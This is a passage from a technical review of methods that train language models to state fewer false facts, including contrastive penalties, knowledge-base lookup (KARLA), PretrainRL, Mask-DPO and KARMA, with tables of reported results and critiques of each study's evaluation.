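Only the human ratings measured truth, and the raters did not judge the reduced versions of MixCL, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain in factuality came from the penalty.

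### False text without a penalty

Dialogue researchers have also trained on false text without lowering its probability. In *Towards Fewer Hallucinations in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) corrupted the passage a model receives before it replies. Their method, ACK-DEF, replaces some words with synonyms or antonyms, so that Nintendo, for example, might be abolished in 1889 instead of founded. It pairs the more heavily corrupted passages with cautious or noncommittal replies and trains on these pairs in the ordinary way.

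In a human evaluation of 400 samples, the share of replies with "hallucinations" fell from 23.0% to 15.3%. The largest drop, from 21.7% to 5.7%, was on passages corrupted with antonyms. The model had learned to rely less on corrupted passages, often by giving replies such as "That sounds pretty good". With correct passages, the share did not fall (13% before and 14% after).

### What storing facts in the weights buys

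MixCL is closed-book, but some of the systems it was compared with search Wikipedia before replying. The two strongest of these were KnowledGPT, which combines a passage selector with GPT-2, and KnowBART, which pairs one with BART-Large and has 600 million parameters. The overlap scores below are for the setting where these systems search all of Wikipedia.

| System | Knowledge F1, seen | Knowledge F1, unseen | Factuality, seen | Factuality, unseen |
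|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixCL | 22.3 | 18.0 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| KnowledGPT | 22.2 | 20.0 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| KnowBART | 21.3 | 22.5 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

MixCL's clearest benefit was speed: it replied in 0.05 seconds, about five times as fast as the best retrieval systems. It also couldn't be misled by bad search results. When a user who had taken up archery asked how to enter a competition, KnowledGPT recommended starting with chess, and another retrieval system brought up chocolate drinks from 1900 BC. MixCL suggested the World Archery Championship.

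On unseen topics, KnowBART scored 4.5 points higher than MixCL on knowledge F1 and 1.4 points higher on F1. The 0.04 difference in factuality is too small to mean much with 100 examples. Sun and colleagues think MixCL fell behind because fine-tuning made it forget facts, and they list forgetting as the method's main limitation. Retrieval avoids this problem because fine-tuning doesn't change the facts stored in Wikipedia.

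### Looking facts up while writing

Newer systems look up facts while generating text. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to query a knowledge base in the middle of a sentence. To state the population of Paris, the model writes a special token for the relation "population" and then the subject, "Paris". The system pauses generation, finds the matching entry, inserts 2,047,602 and lets the model continue. If the knowledge base has no answer, the system inserts a failure marker and the model relies on its weights instead.

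The knowledge base is YAGO, which has 109 million facts about 49 million entities. Crespin and colleagues sampled facts from it so that every relation was well represented, and had GPT-5 mini turn them into 36,929 short encyclopedic paragraphs that already contained the queries. The training loss is cross-entropy with a weight of 1 or 0 for each token, and the inserted facts have a weight of 0. MixCL lowers the probability of tokens labelled 0, but this loss ignores tokens with a weight of 0, so the model learns what to query and how to use the answer but isn't trained to memorise it. In 10% of the training queries, the failure marker replaces the answer.

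Crespin and colleagues tested the models on 1,399 questions about little-known subjects from a set called PopQA, and on biographies of 100 people. For the biographies, the score is factual precision, checked against Wikipedia. One rival, graph retrieval, places everything YAGO directly records about the subject in the prompt. All figures are percentages:

| System | PopQA, 0.6B | PopQA, 8B | Biographies, 0.6B | Biographies, 8B |
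|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.4 | 27.3 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| KARLA, every query fails | 17.7 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 35.9 |
| KARLA, no description in prompt | 56.0 | 66.4 | 24.5 | 38.7 |
| KARLA | 78.6 | 80.6 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| Graph retrieval | 54.5 | 58.7 | 53.1 | 58.2 |

On PopQA, the smallest model with lookup answered nearly three times as many questions correctly as the 8B base model. When every query failed, accuracy fell to about the base model's level, so the gain came from the knowledge base rather than from facts learned in training.

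KARLA's results on biographies were less favorable. Before writing, KARLA adds a short description of the subject to the prompt. Without this description, the 0.6B model scored 24.5%, barely above the base model, so most of its gain on biographies depended on text supplied in advance, as in ordinary retrieval. Crespin and colleagues write that KARLA beat graph retrieval on both tests, but on biographies it did so at only one of the four model sizes (4B). KARLA's biographies did contain more claims. At 8B, each had about 39, compared with 30 for graph retrieval, which works out to roughly 23 supported and 17 unsupported claims for KARLA, and 18 supported and 13 unsupported for graph retrieval.

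The strongest case for lookup is that facts change. Crespin and colleagues gave each of 400 entities the facts of another entity of the same type, so Paris might get London's population, area and location, and asked 1,072 questions about the altered facts. KARLA gave the altered answer 96.1% of the time with no further training, while models without lookup needed hundreds of fine-tuning steps to approach acceptable accuracy. Graph retrieval gave the altered answer 87.3% of the time, but only 77.8% for the most popular quarter of the entities, where the model sometimes gave the answer it had learned in training instead of the one in the prompt. A contrastive method stores its facts in the weights, so it would need new training pairs and another round of training for every change.

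Lookup also has drawbacks. KARLA can use only the relations it was trained on, and adding one requires more training. If a query has several correct answers, the system picks one at random, which works for a sentence about an award Elvis Presley won but not for a question about a particular award. Each query also has to identify the right entity, which KARLA does with a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the 0.6B version uses more parameters in total than its name suggests. A simpler matching method changed PopQA accuracy by only about a point, but the subjects of those questions had already been made unambiguous.

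Crespin and colleagues did not compare KARLA with a contrastively trained model. They trained a version on the same paragraphs without queries, but left it out of the PopQA and biography results. Two related projects trained models from scratch and compared them on the same data. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) left looked-up facts out of the pretraining loss. Their 382-million-parameter model reached 31.9% factual precision on biographies, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same Wikipedia text.

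In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the written query with a vector from inside the network. They trained it with a contrastive loss that matches each query to the right question and separates it from others in the batch, so this loss never penalises a false answer. Their 360-million-parameter model answered 46.5% of PopQA questions, against 16.2% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. Most of the PopQA errors they examined came from retrieving the wrong entry, some from not looking anything up, and very few from misusing a correct entry.

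With lookup turned off, the same model answered 13.5% of PopQA questions, slightly fewer than the ordinary one. On a test of completing factual statements, its score fell from 47.4% to 27.4%, while the ordinary model scored 46.3%. KARLA largely avoids this loss because it starts from a pretrained model. When every query failed, it did about as well on PopQA as the model it was built from. But the 8B version still answered only 27% of the questions, so better knowledge in the weights would help whenever the knowledge base has no answer.

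## Contrast on knowledge-graph triples during continued pretraining

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba released PretrainRL, a method for improving the facts stored in a model's weights. It continues pretraining a base model on short questions made from Wikidata triples. Each question comes with its correct answer and several wrong ones that the model tends to give. The loss combines cross-entropy on the correct answer with DPO on pairs of correct and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also trained models with each term alone, so their results are some of the most direct evidence on what a contrastive term adds.

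### Frequent facts and rare ones

Liu and colleagues attribute factual errors to an imbalance in the pretraining text. In their example, "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model could then learn that shoes are red regardless of brand. It would be learning P(o | p), the probability of an object o given the relation p, when it should learn P(o | s, p), which also depends on the subject s. Such a model would call Brand B's shoes red even if the prompt emphasised the brand.

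They derive this from the training objective, which they write as maximising

ξ₁ P(o₁ | s₁, p) + ξ₂ P(o₂ | s₂, p)

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the frequencies of the two facts. If this were the objective, a model that always answered "red" would score 1,000 out of a possible 1,001, and the rare fact would hardly matter. But cross-entropy adds up the logarithms of the probabilities, which makes a confident mistake on the rare fact expensive. The best a model can do without using the brand is to give "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 for both. Its total loss over the 1,001 sentences is then about 7.9, and 6.9 of that comes from the one sentence about Brand B. A model that does use the brand can bring the loss close to zero.

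So the objective does not favour the shortcut. At most, it is slow to move the model past it, because the average loss is already below 0.01 and only one sentence in a thousand produces a large gradient. The argument has to be about how fast a model learns rare facts, or how many it can store.

There is good evidence that models take the shortcut early in training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented biographies. The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was, and paid little attention to people's names. Their performance then plateaued for a period almost proportional to the number of people, before they learned which facts belonged to whom. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter, probably because the attention to names that a model learns from frequent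 people also works for everyone else. After the plateau, however, the imbalance slowed the learning of facts about the rarest people.

The shortcut can also persist after training. Zhang, Li and colleagues had already described much the same problem in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). For a follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), the group trained models from scratch on artificial sentences where one pattern was 2 to 100 times as frequent as another. After converging, the models still sometimes gave the frequent answer to the rare prompt, and the rate of this error rose in proportion to the logarithm of the frequency ratio. Larger models made the error more often.

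The evidence from real questions is mixed. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reports that models often answer "red" when asked for the colour of something, as the shoe example predicts. But it also suggests that models guess nationalities and countries from clues in the subject's name, which means they use the subject, if only superficially. In Liu and colleagues' opening example, a model asked for the capital of Arno answered "Rome" instead of "Florence". Rome and Arno are both in Italy, so this model probably did not ignore the subject either.

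A correlation between frequency and accuracy also does not show that frequent facts crowd out rare ones. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), accuracy on questions about films and songs depended most on how often the subject and the answer occurred together. Models may simply learn little from facts mentioned only a few times, whether or not a more frequent fact competes with them. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared 600 entities at three levels of popularity. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24% for the least popular group to 39% for the most popular, but its precision rose only from 76% to 79%. It recalled less about obscure entities, but its statements about them were only slightly more likely to be false. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose more, from 51% to 63%, which fits the crowding explanation better.

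### Finding likely wrong answers

Developers rarely publish their pretraining text, so Liu and colleagues cannot count how often each fact occurs in it. They use the model's answers as a substitute, assuming that a model tends to produce the objects that appeared most often in its pretraining text.

The method collects these answers with beam search, which builds many answers in parallel. At each step, beam search extends every partial answer by one token and keeps the 50 most probable results. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

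One of their questions is "What is Yungay the capital of?" The correct answer, "Yungay Province", ranked 29th of 50, with a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻³³. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had kept a latent memory of the fact. But a model could also produce this answer by adding "Province" to the name in the question. The probability is strangely low for a short phrase in the top 50, so it may also cover text the model generated after the answer.

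Liu and colleagues draw the negatives for Yungay from the model's answers to all questions of the same type, such as all "capital of" questions, rather than from Yungay's own list of 50. They combine these answers and keep the 20 that the model gives most often. For each training question, they pick five of the 20 at random, leaving out the correct answer, and pair each with the correct one. To save computation, they suggest building the pool from 1,000 questions of each type. On the EntityQuestions dataset, this produced a top 20 close to the one from all the questions, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 between the two frequency distributions.

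Pooling makes sense if the diagnosis is right and the model answers from the relation alone, because its most common answers to that relation are then the ones to suppress. Each of them becomes a negative for about a quarter of the questions. Pooling is less effective for mistakes that depend on the subject. A common answer to "capital of" questions may be one the model would never give for Yungay, and penalising unlikely answers with DPO can do harm.

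Pooling could also produce false negatives, since a common answer may be true of many subjects. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk in PopQA by keeping only subjects with a single recorded answer. This filter helps less where the knowledge base is incomplete. For example, a film recorded only as a comedy may also be a drama, and more than 1,500 of the remaining questions ask for a genre.

The DPO term of the loss covers only the answer tokens and uses β = 0.1, while the cross-entropy term also covers the question. Liu and colleagues do not give the cross-entropy term's weight. They describe the principle as "debiasing then learning", meaning that training first lowers the probability of falsehoods to make room for the truth, but both terms of the loss act at every step.

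### Three sets of questions

*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata triples with templates such as "Who was the composer of ...?" It covers many little-known subjects and measures a subject's popularity by monthly views of its Wikipedia page. This seems a reasonable proxy, since *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.70 between page views and the log-probabilities that 22 models gave to entities' names. In the original tests, GPT-3 answered 35% of PopQA correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it scored 19%, hardly better than the 15% scored by GPT-Neo 6B, a much smaller model. Liu and colleagues used 12,518 of the PopQA questions.

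Their second set has 16,390 questions and comes from *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping group. The questions ask for a subject's capital, industry, location, material, colour or shape, and most have few plausible answers.

The third is EntityQuestions, which Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built to test search systems in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, with questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" It covers 24 Wikidata relations and leaves out those with only a few possible answers, such as gender. Liu and colleagues give its size as 17,000, 170,000 and 1.75 million questions in different places. The table in their appendix adds up to 174,797, so the smallest and largest figures appear to be off by a factor of ten. If so, the 8.7 million training pairs they report should be about 870,000.

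These are the accuracies for the two sets on which they compared the losses, in percent:

| Model and questions | Base model | DPO alone | Cross-entropy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 13.05 | 9.67 | 29.97 | 37.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16.32 | 13.08 | 38.53 | 48.61 |
| Llama3-8B, PopQA | 23.66 | 15.68 | 13.40 | 50.16 |
| Qwen3-4B, Wikidata | 20.65 | 33.84 | 37.42 | 46.20 |
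| Qwen3-8B, Wikidata | 23.96 | 38.51 | 31.45 | 47.58 |
| Llama3-8B, Wikidata | 27.60 | 54.42 | 53.16 | 64.69 |

The full method raised Qwen3-14B's score on PopQA from 19.41% to 63.44%. On EntityQuestions, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 16.39% to 28.22% and Qwen3-8B's from 21.45% to 31.39%. Liu and colleagues report no run with cross-entropy alone for these three comparisons, so the contrastive term's contribution can't be separated from that of the rest of the method.

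### How much the false answers add

On PopQA, the full method improved Qwen3-4B by 24.6 points over the base model. Cross-entropy alone gained 16.9 points, about two thirds of the total, and adding DPO gained the other 7.7. The split was almost the same for Qwen3-8B. On the Wikidata questions, the contrastive term added 9 to 16 points.

The largest gap in the table, 37 points for Llama3-8B on PopQA, is also the least trustworthy. Training with cross-entropy alone cut this model's accuracy on PopQA from 23.66% to 13.40%, although it raised the model's accuracy on the Wikidata questions and the accuracy of both Qwen models on PopQA. Something probably went wrong in that run, such as an unsuitable learning rate. All the methods used the same training settings, so the comparison is fair only if those settings suit them all equally well.

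DPO alone lowered accuracy on PopQA but raised it on the Wikidata questions, where it beat cross-entropy alone for both 8B models. One possible reason is the difference in hit rate, the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the 50 that beam search finds. For the untrained Qwen3-4B, the hit rate was 67% on the Wikidata questions and only 32% on PopQA. Suppressing a few common wrong colours can bring the right colour to the top if it is already on the list, but suppressing wrong composers mostly promotes other wrong composers when the right one is missing.

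Hit rates also show a cost of the contrastive term:

| Hit rate (%) | Base model | DPO alone | Cross-entropy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 31.60 | 18.06 | 60.36 | 66.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, Wikidata | 66.96 | 47.46 | 79.32 | 78.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikidata | 70.43 | 49.49 | 78.78 | 77.10 |
| Llama3-8B, Wikidata | 74.14 | 62.54 | 89.35 | 80.79 |

On the Wikidata questions, adding DPO to cross-entropy raised accuracy in all three models but lowered the hit rate, by almost 9 points for Llama3-8B. The contrastive term moved some correct answers from lower on the list to first place and pushed others off the list. On PopQA, adding DPO raised both accuracy and hit rate for the Qwen models.

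The choice of negatives seems to matter a lot. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues replaced the model's own common answers with objects drawn at random from the most popular 10% in PopQA. Qwen3-4B then scored 24.75% and Qwen3-8B 35.47%, both worse than with cross-entropy and no negatives. This is some evidence against the diagnosis, which implies that popular objects crowd out the rest. But Liu and colleagues don't say whether they drew negatives of the right type for each question. If they didn't, a question about someone's father could have had "drama" as its wrong answer, which would teach the model nothing useful.

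*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) had used a loss of the same form two years earlier to train models on mathematical reasoning. There, too, the probability of the correct responses fell during training with DPO alone and rose once the loss included cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues used this method as a baseline, and it scored 32.50% with Qwen3-4B on PopQA, only 2.5 points above cross-entropy alone. This again suggests that much of the benefit depends on the choice of negatives.

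Even the 7.7 points for Qwen3-4B may not all come from the false answers. DPO also raises the probability of the correct answer, and it acts only on answer tokens, whereas the cross-entropy term also trains the model to predict the question. Adding DPO therefore gives the correct answer more weight in training. A run with cross-entropy on the answer tokens alone, at a higher weight, would have shown how much this extra weight contributes.

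The experiment also lacks a control for longer training. By the description of the method, the model should have seen each correct PopQA answer about 15 times, yet with cross-entropy alone it still got 70% of the questions wrong. More passes through the correct answers might have closed the gap, since the model that Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned on invented places such as "Bergadena" completely learned a far larger set of new facts. But repetition can also hurt. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* describes models that retained facts better the more often those facts appeared in pretraining, up to a threshold, and then did worse than models that had not seen the added facts.

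Some of the numbers look wrong. Liu and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question a score of 1 if the correct answer is first on the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. This average can't be lower than the share of questions with the correct answer in first place, but for Llama3-8B on PopQA with the full method, it is 38.63% and the accuracy is 50.16%. Generating the answers differently for the two measures might explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues also label the comparison of popular negatives as PopQA, but its base-model scores are those from EntityQuestions. They published the paper at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a critique since.

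### Training and testing on the same questions

The appendix strongly suggests that Liu and colleagues trained the models on the same questions they used to test them. It lists 12,518 PopQA questions as the evaluation set. For training, they repeated a set of "13k" questions three times to get 38,000 samples, which is close to three times 12,518 (37,554). They describe no held-out questions. For EntityQuestions, the evaluation set of 174,797 questions is nearly the size of the dataset's training split, which has 176,560 questions according to *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (2024). The dataset has a test split of 22,075 questions that they could have used.

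So the accuracies measure how many of the training answers a model can repeat. Comparing the loss functions is still informative because every version trained on the same answers, and the comparison suggests that the false answers helped the models memorise or retrieve the true ones. Liu and colleagues say that commercial models do poorly on PopQA, but that comparison means very little because those models weren't trained on the answers in this way.

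At least some of the memorised facts were probably new or nearly new to the models. Before training, the correct answer was among Qwen3-14B's top 50 for only 42% of PopQA questions, but after training the model answered 63% correctly, so reordering its earlier answers can't fully explain the result. Reordering could explain the Wikidata results, because every model's accuracy after training was below its top-50 hit rate before training.

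A held-out test would instead measure whether training helps with questions the model has not seen. A model that learns who composed one film's music does not learn who composed another's, so any gain on unseen questions would have to come from better recall of facts stored in pretraining, or from better guessing. If the diagnosis is right and a bias towards common answers hides facts that the model knows, removing the bias should help with questions outside the training set too. Liu and colleagues did not test this, though they could easily have started by training on PopQA and testing on the Wikidata questions.

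They also used the same question templates in training and testing. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this in their biographies by testing each person's facts in sentences the model had not seen for that person. Different wording is still a fairly weak test. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) found that models trained on simple statements of fact tend to learn which words occur together, which is enough to answer a direct question but not to use the fact in reasoning. PretrainRL trains on even simpler text, and all its factual tests are direct questions.

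### Effects on other abilities

Liu and colleagues argue that developers should do this kind of training before a model learns to follow instructions, when its knowledge is easier to change. In their own tests, however, the base version of Qwen3-4B gained only slightly more from the method than the instruction-tuned version. The base version gained 24.6 points on PopQA and 25.6 on the Wikidata questions, compared with 22.5 and 23.5 for the instruction-tuned version.

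They also ran Qwen3-4B on five general benchmarks before and after training, and compared it with a version trained by SFT. Scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | Base model | PretrainRL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 50.81 | 49.06 | 29.38 |
| MMLU (exam questions in English) | 52.39 | 52.01 | 31.76 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 14.46 | 17.22 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.62 | 80.97 | 0.53 |
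| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.80 | 66.07 | 4.02 |

Liu and colleagues report no noticeable overall decline with PretrainRL. That is a fair description of the MMLU results, but a 5.7-point loss on BBH is not small for a method meant to preserve other abilities.

The SFT model did so badly that it makes a poor baseline. Its scores on the two exam benchmarks are not far above the 25% expected from random guessing with four options, and it solved almost no mathematics problems. Perhaps training on very short answers stopped it from writing out its reasoning, or perhaps the run failed. Liu and colleagues do not give the run's settings. The table also has no row for continued pretraining with cross-entropy alone, which would show whether the DPO term protects a model's other abilities or contributes to the drop in its BBH score.

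## Aiming the penalty at the tokens that carry the fact

In PretrainRL, the rejected text is only a short answer such as "Rome", so almost every penalized token is part of the mistake. In longer text, most tokens in a false sentence are harmless, but penalizing the whole sentence penalizes them too.

### From whole responses to single tokens

Take a true sentence of twenty tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as one: "Marie Curie, who later won two Nobel Prizes, was born in Warsaw, Poland, in 1867." The negative has "Paris" and "France" in place of "Warsaw" and "Poland", so it differs in two tokens. Suppose it appears in a response with four other sentences of the same length, all true. A developer could apply the penalty at any of five levels:

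| Level | What the penalty covers | Tokens | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | All five sentences | 100 | 2% |
| Sentence | The sentence about Curie | 20 | 10% |
| Span | "Paris, France" | 3 | 67% |
| Entity slot | "Paris" and "France", each compared with another name for the same position | 2 | 100% |
| Token | Any tokens the developer selects, such as "Paris" and "France" | 2 | 100% |

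A token-level penalty needs only a weight for each token, whereas a slot-level penalty needs a sentence template and alternative names to fill it. A token-level penalty could even exempt "France", which is the right country for Paris. MixCL labels whole spans, so it penalises "Quebec" along with "Montreal".

The 2% in the first row is realistic. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the share of wrong tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions. The average was 2.77% and the median was 1.87%.

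DPO on a pair of nearly identical sentences wastes less of its signal than the table suggests, because the thirteen tokens before the first name have the same probabilities in both sentences and cancel in the loss. The other seven don't cancel, so DPO makes "in 1867" less likely after "Paris, France" even though the year is right. When the model has written two quite different responses, almost nothing cancels, and DPO lowers the probability of true sentences in the rejected response along with the false ones.

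### Labels for each sentence

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) was an early attempt to fix this. It builds on KTO, a relative of DPO that trains on individual responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs. KTO makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to a reference model. GPT-3.5 splits each response into atomic facts and checks them against Wikipedia passages. A response is good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75. This score combines factual precision with a measure of recall that is highest when the response makes at least 100 claims. A sentence is good only if Wikipedia supports every fact in it. The training loss is the KTO loss on responses plus twice the KTO loss on sentences.

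After one round of training, Gemma-2B had an F1@100 of 77.1 with the sentence-level loss and 73.1 without it. Its factual precision was 78.4% with the loss and 73.3% without it. Huang and Chen found that the sentence-level loss sometimes made training unstable. Three rounds raised F1@100 from 61.7 to 86.5, mostly by making answers longer. Precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, while the number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135. By these averages, unsupported claims per answer rose from about 15 to 28.

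Two years later, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the result in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. The released Llama-3-8B model scored 2.7 points higher than its base model on F1@100, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. But when they retrained Gemma-2B without the general preference data included in the original recipe, its score fell by 2.6 points. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B with FactAlign, using a small adapter, and found no significant gain over the same model without FactAlign on any of four tests.

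Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, applied sentence labels to DPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote several answers to each of 8,046 questions, and an annotator model called ANAH-v2 marked each sentence as correct or incorrect. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences formed a pair. The DPO margin then counts only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one:

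m = β Σ_(i correct in y_w) ln [π(s_i)/π_ref(s_i)] − β Σ_(j incorrect in y_l) ln [π(s_j)/π_ref(s_j)]

where the probability of each sentence s depends on the prompt and all earlier sentences. If the five-sentence response about Curie were the rejected one, this mask would spare the 80 tokens of the true sentences. It would still penalise 18 harmless tokens in the false one.

The measured benefit of the mask depends heavily on the evaluator. ANAH-v2, which also labelled the training data, rated 49.2% of sentences correct before training, 68.4% after ordinary DPO and 77.5% after Mask-DPO. The scores on FActScore, a separate automatic measure of factual precision, were 19.4%, 23.4% and 25.6%, so the mask added about 2 points instead of 9. With the mask, each answer contained about 5.9 correct facts instead of 5.7, and 18.6 incorrect ones instead of 19.0.

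On biographies, a kind of text absent from training, precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Incorrect facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Gu and colleagues do not report results on this test for the same DPO without the mask. FactTune, another DPO method without a mask, reached 38.0% precision with 15.9 correct facts per biography, so the mask may have contributed little here.

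The gains carried over to topics outside the training set, and covering more topics helped. With a third of the data, training on one question about each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while three questions about each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. Gu and colleagues suggest that training changes the model's stored knowledge, because the untrained model still scored lower when ANAH-v2 picked the best of many answers, though the gap narrowed from 23 points with one answer to 13 with 256.

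### Alternative paths through a graph

Finding the wrong tokens in free text requires a good annotator. KARMA, which Choi and colleagues published in July 2026, avoids this need by generating sentences that differ only in certain names.

The method starts with two entities in a knowledge graph and a pattern of relations between them. In one example, the first entity is the internal carotid artery and the last is a cell-signalling pathway. The pattern runs from the artery to a disease, then a drug, then a gene, then the pathway. A program lists every path that fits and gives each a support score:

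support(path) = Σ_e (number of listed paths that contain e)

where the sum runs over the entities between the two ends. The path with the highest score becomes the chosen one. The program then works down the list, skipping paths that overlap too much with those already selected, until it has four. In the example, all four go through migraine and the gene HTR2A. The chosen path has ergotamine as the drug, and the rejected paths have cyproheptadine, methylergometrine and cyclobenzaprine.

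A shared template turns the paths into text, so the four passages are identical except for the drug. This step doesn't use a language model. Choi and colleagues generated a million training examples each for biomedicine, computer science and chemistry.

### The three losses in KARMA

The training method, Slot-Parallel Alignment, compares names within each slot. Let ℓ(e) be the average log-probability per token of a name e, and let r(e) be the amount by which ℓ(e) has risen since training began. The preference loss is the average, over all slots and rejected names, of

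[r(chosen name) − r(rejected name) − 1/(2β)]²

With β = 0.1, the target margin is 5, so for one-token names, the ratio of the chosen name's probability to the rejected one's should grow about 148-fold (e⁵). Beyond that point the loss rises again, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as its margin grows. If a slot holds the same name in every path, like "migraine" above, the two r terms are always equal and the slot has no effect on training.

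An anchor loss applies cross-entropy to the chosen names, which prevents the margin from growing only because both names lose probability at different rates. A template loss applies cross-entropy to the shared words. The total is

L = L_preference + 0.5 L_anchor + 0.1 L_template

When the model predicts a rejected name or a template word, the earlier slots in its context always contain the chosen names. This avoids a flaw in MixCL, which can train a model to write "the capital of France" after "Montreal".

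To check the aim, Choi and colleagues measured how sensitive each loss was to names, relative to template words:

| Loss | Chosen names | Rejected names |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| TDPO | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| KARMA | 2.18 | 0.96 |

TDPO is a version of DPO that limits the model's drift from its reference token by token, but it has no information about which tokens are names. KARMA concentrates on names, but only on the chosen ones, partly because the chosen name takes part in three comparisons and each rejected name in one. So although KARMA is contrastive, it pushes the model towards the chosen name more strongly than away from any one rejected name.

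### Rejected paths can be true

Every rejected path in the migraine example comes from the graph, so the graph records each of its links as a fact. By that standard, the passages about the rejected drugs are as true as the chosen one, but they contain entities that occur in fewer of the listed paths. KARMA therefore trains the model to prefer one set of recorded facts to another, which differs from lowering the probability of a factual error such as "Montreal" as Thierry Henry's birthplace.

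To test the support score, Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the most plausible path in each of 10,000 groups of four. It agreed with the support score in 74.8% of the groups, compared with 25% expected by chance. In most of the disagreements, the two picks shared one or two of their three middle entities. In one case, they differed only in whether the path to hypertension went through hydroflumethiazide or furosemide, two closely related drugs. GPT-4 was also an unreliable judge, because in 41% of the disagreements its explanation mentioned an entity from a path it had not picked.

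The study supports the ranking as a rough guide to plausibility. It can't show how many rejected paths are false, because GPT-4 only had to name the best one.

### KARMA against other training on the same data

All the tests were exam-style questions, mostly multiple choice, and the main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are its average scores, in percent, over three tests in each field:

| Training | Computer science | Chemistry |
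|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 27.0 |
| SFT on other open data | 46.8 | 28.2 |
| SFT on KARMA's chosen passages | 33.4 | 22.4 |
| DPO, one rejected passage | 40.1 | 32.2 |
| DPO, several rejected passages | 45.9 | 31.0 |
| TDPO | 47.3 | 33.1 |
| KARMA | 48.4 | 34.3 |

SFT on the same chosen passages did worse than no training at all. Choi and colleagues think the model mostly learned the repetitive template wording, which KARMA gives a low weight. If so, the comparison is unfair to cross-entropy. They did not run a better control, which would drop only the preference loss and keep the anchor and template losses at their usual weights. Training with the preference loss alone raised the chemistry score from the untrained model's 27.0% to 32.2%, which was most of the full method's gain.

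The slot-level loss beat TDPO by only about one point in each field, and in these runs KARMA had more rejected passages to learn from. When both methods had the same number of rejected passages, on Llama-3.2-3B in chemistry, the gap was wider, at 33.9% to 29.5%. None of the baselines applied DPO to the names alone, which would have been the simplest test of whether better targeting helps.

In biomedicine, KARMA raised the average score over five tests from 46.2% to 59.3%, while SFT on the same passages lowered it to 30.2%. With paths chosen at random instead of by support, KARMA averaged 42.8%. But Choi and colleagues chose the weights of the three losses using three of these five tests, and the results depended heavily on the weights. Raising the template weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the average on those three tests from 53.2% to 34.7%.

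Those tests may also have been very small. All 27 MedQA scores in the tuning experiment are multiples of about 2.35 points, as they would be on a test of roughly 40 questions. The full MedQA test has more than 1,200. The main results report the same score as the best setting in this experiment, 54.1%.

It is also unclear what the model learned. The computer science and chemistry graphs link research papers by citation, so a path in them shows only which paper cites which. The chemistry scores rose even though these paths contain no facts about chemistry. None of the tests measured how many false statements the model makes when it writes freely.

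### Lower confidence without an alternative

PRISM, which Xu and colleagues at Tencent published in April 2026, is a boundary case. It aims at single tokens, but it limits the model's confidence in the training target when that target looks risky, rather than penalising a false alternative.

The training data is about 266,000 user requests with answers by DeepSeek-V3. Some of those answers probably contain unsupported claims, which SFT would teach the model to repeat. The annotations list 3.3 million atomic facts, the tokens that state them, and which sentences rely on earlier ones. Each sentence has a risk score R between 0 and 1. If it directly depends on a riskier sentence, it takes that sentence's score. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they assigned the initial scores.

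Suppose the model gives the target token a probability p and its strongest rival a probability q. The penalty applies only to tokens that state a fact and pass two gates:

- The target is already the model's most probable token.
- It would remain so if its probability fell to (1 − R)p and the other tokens shared the difference in proportion to their probabilities.

With w = 1 − R, the second condition is wp ≥ q(1 − wp)/(1 − p). The full loss is

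L = L_SFT + λ × (1/N) × Σ R × [−ln(1 − p)]

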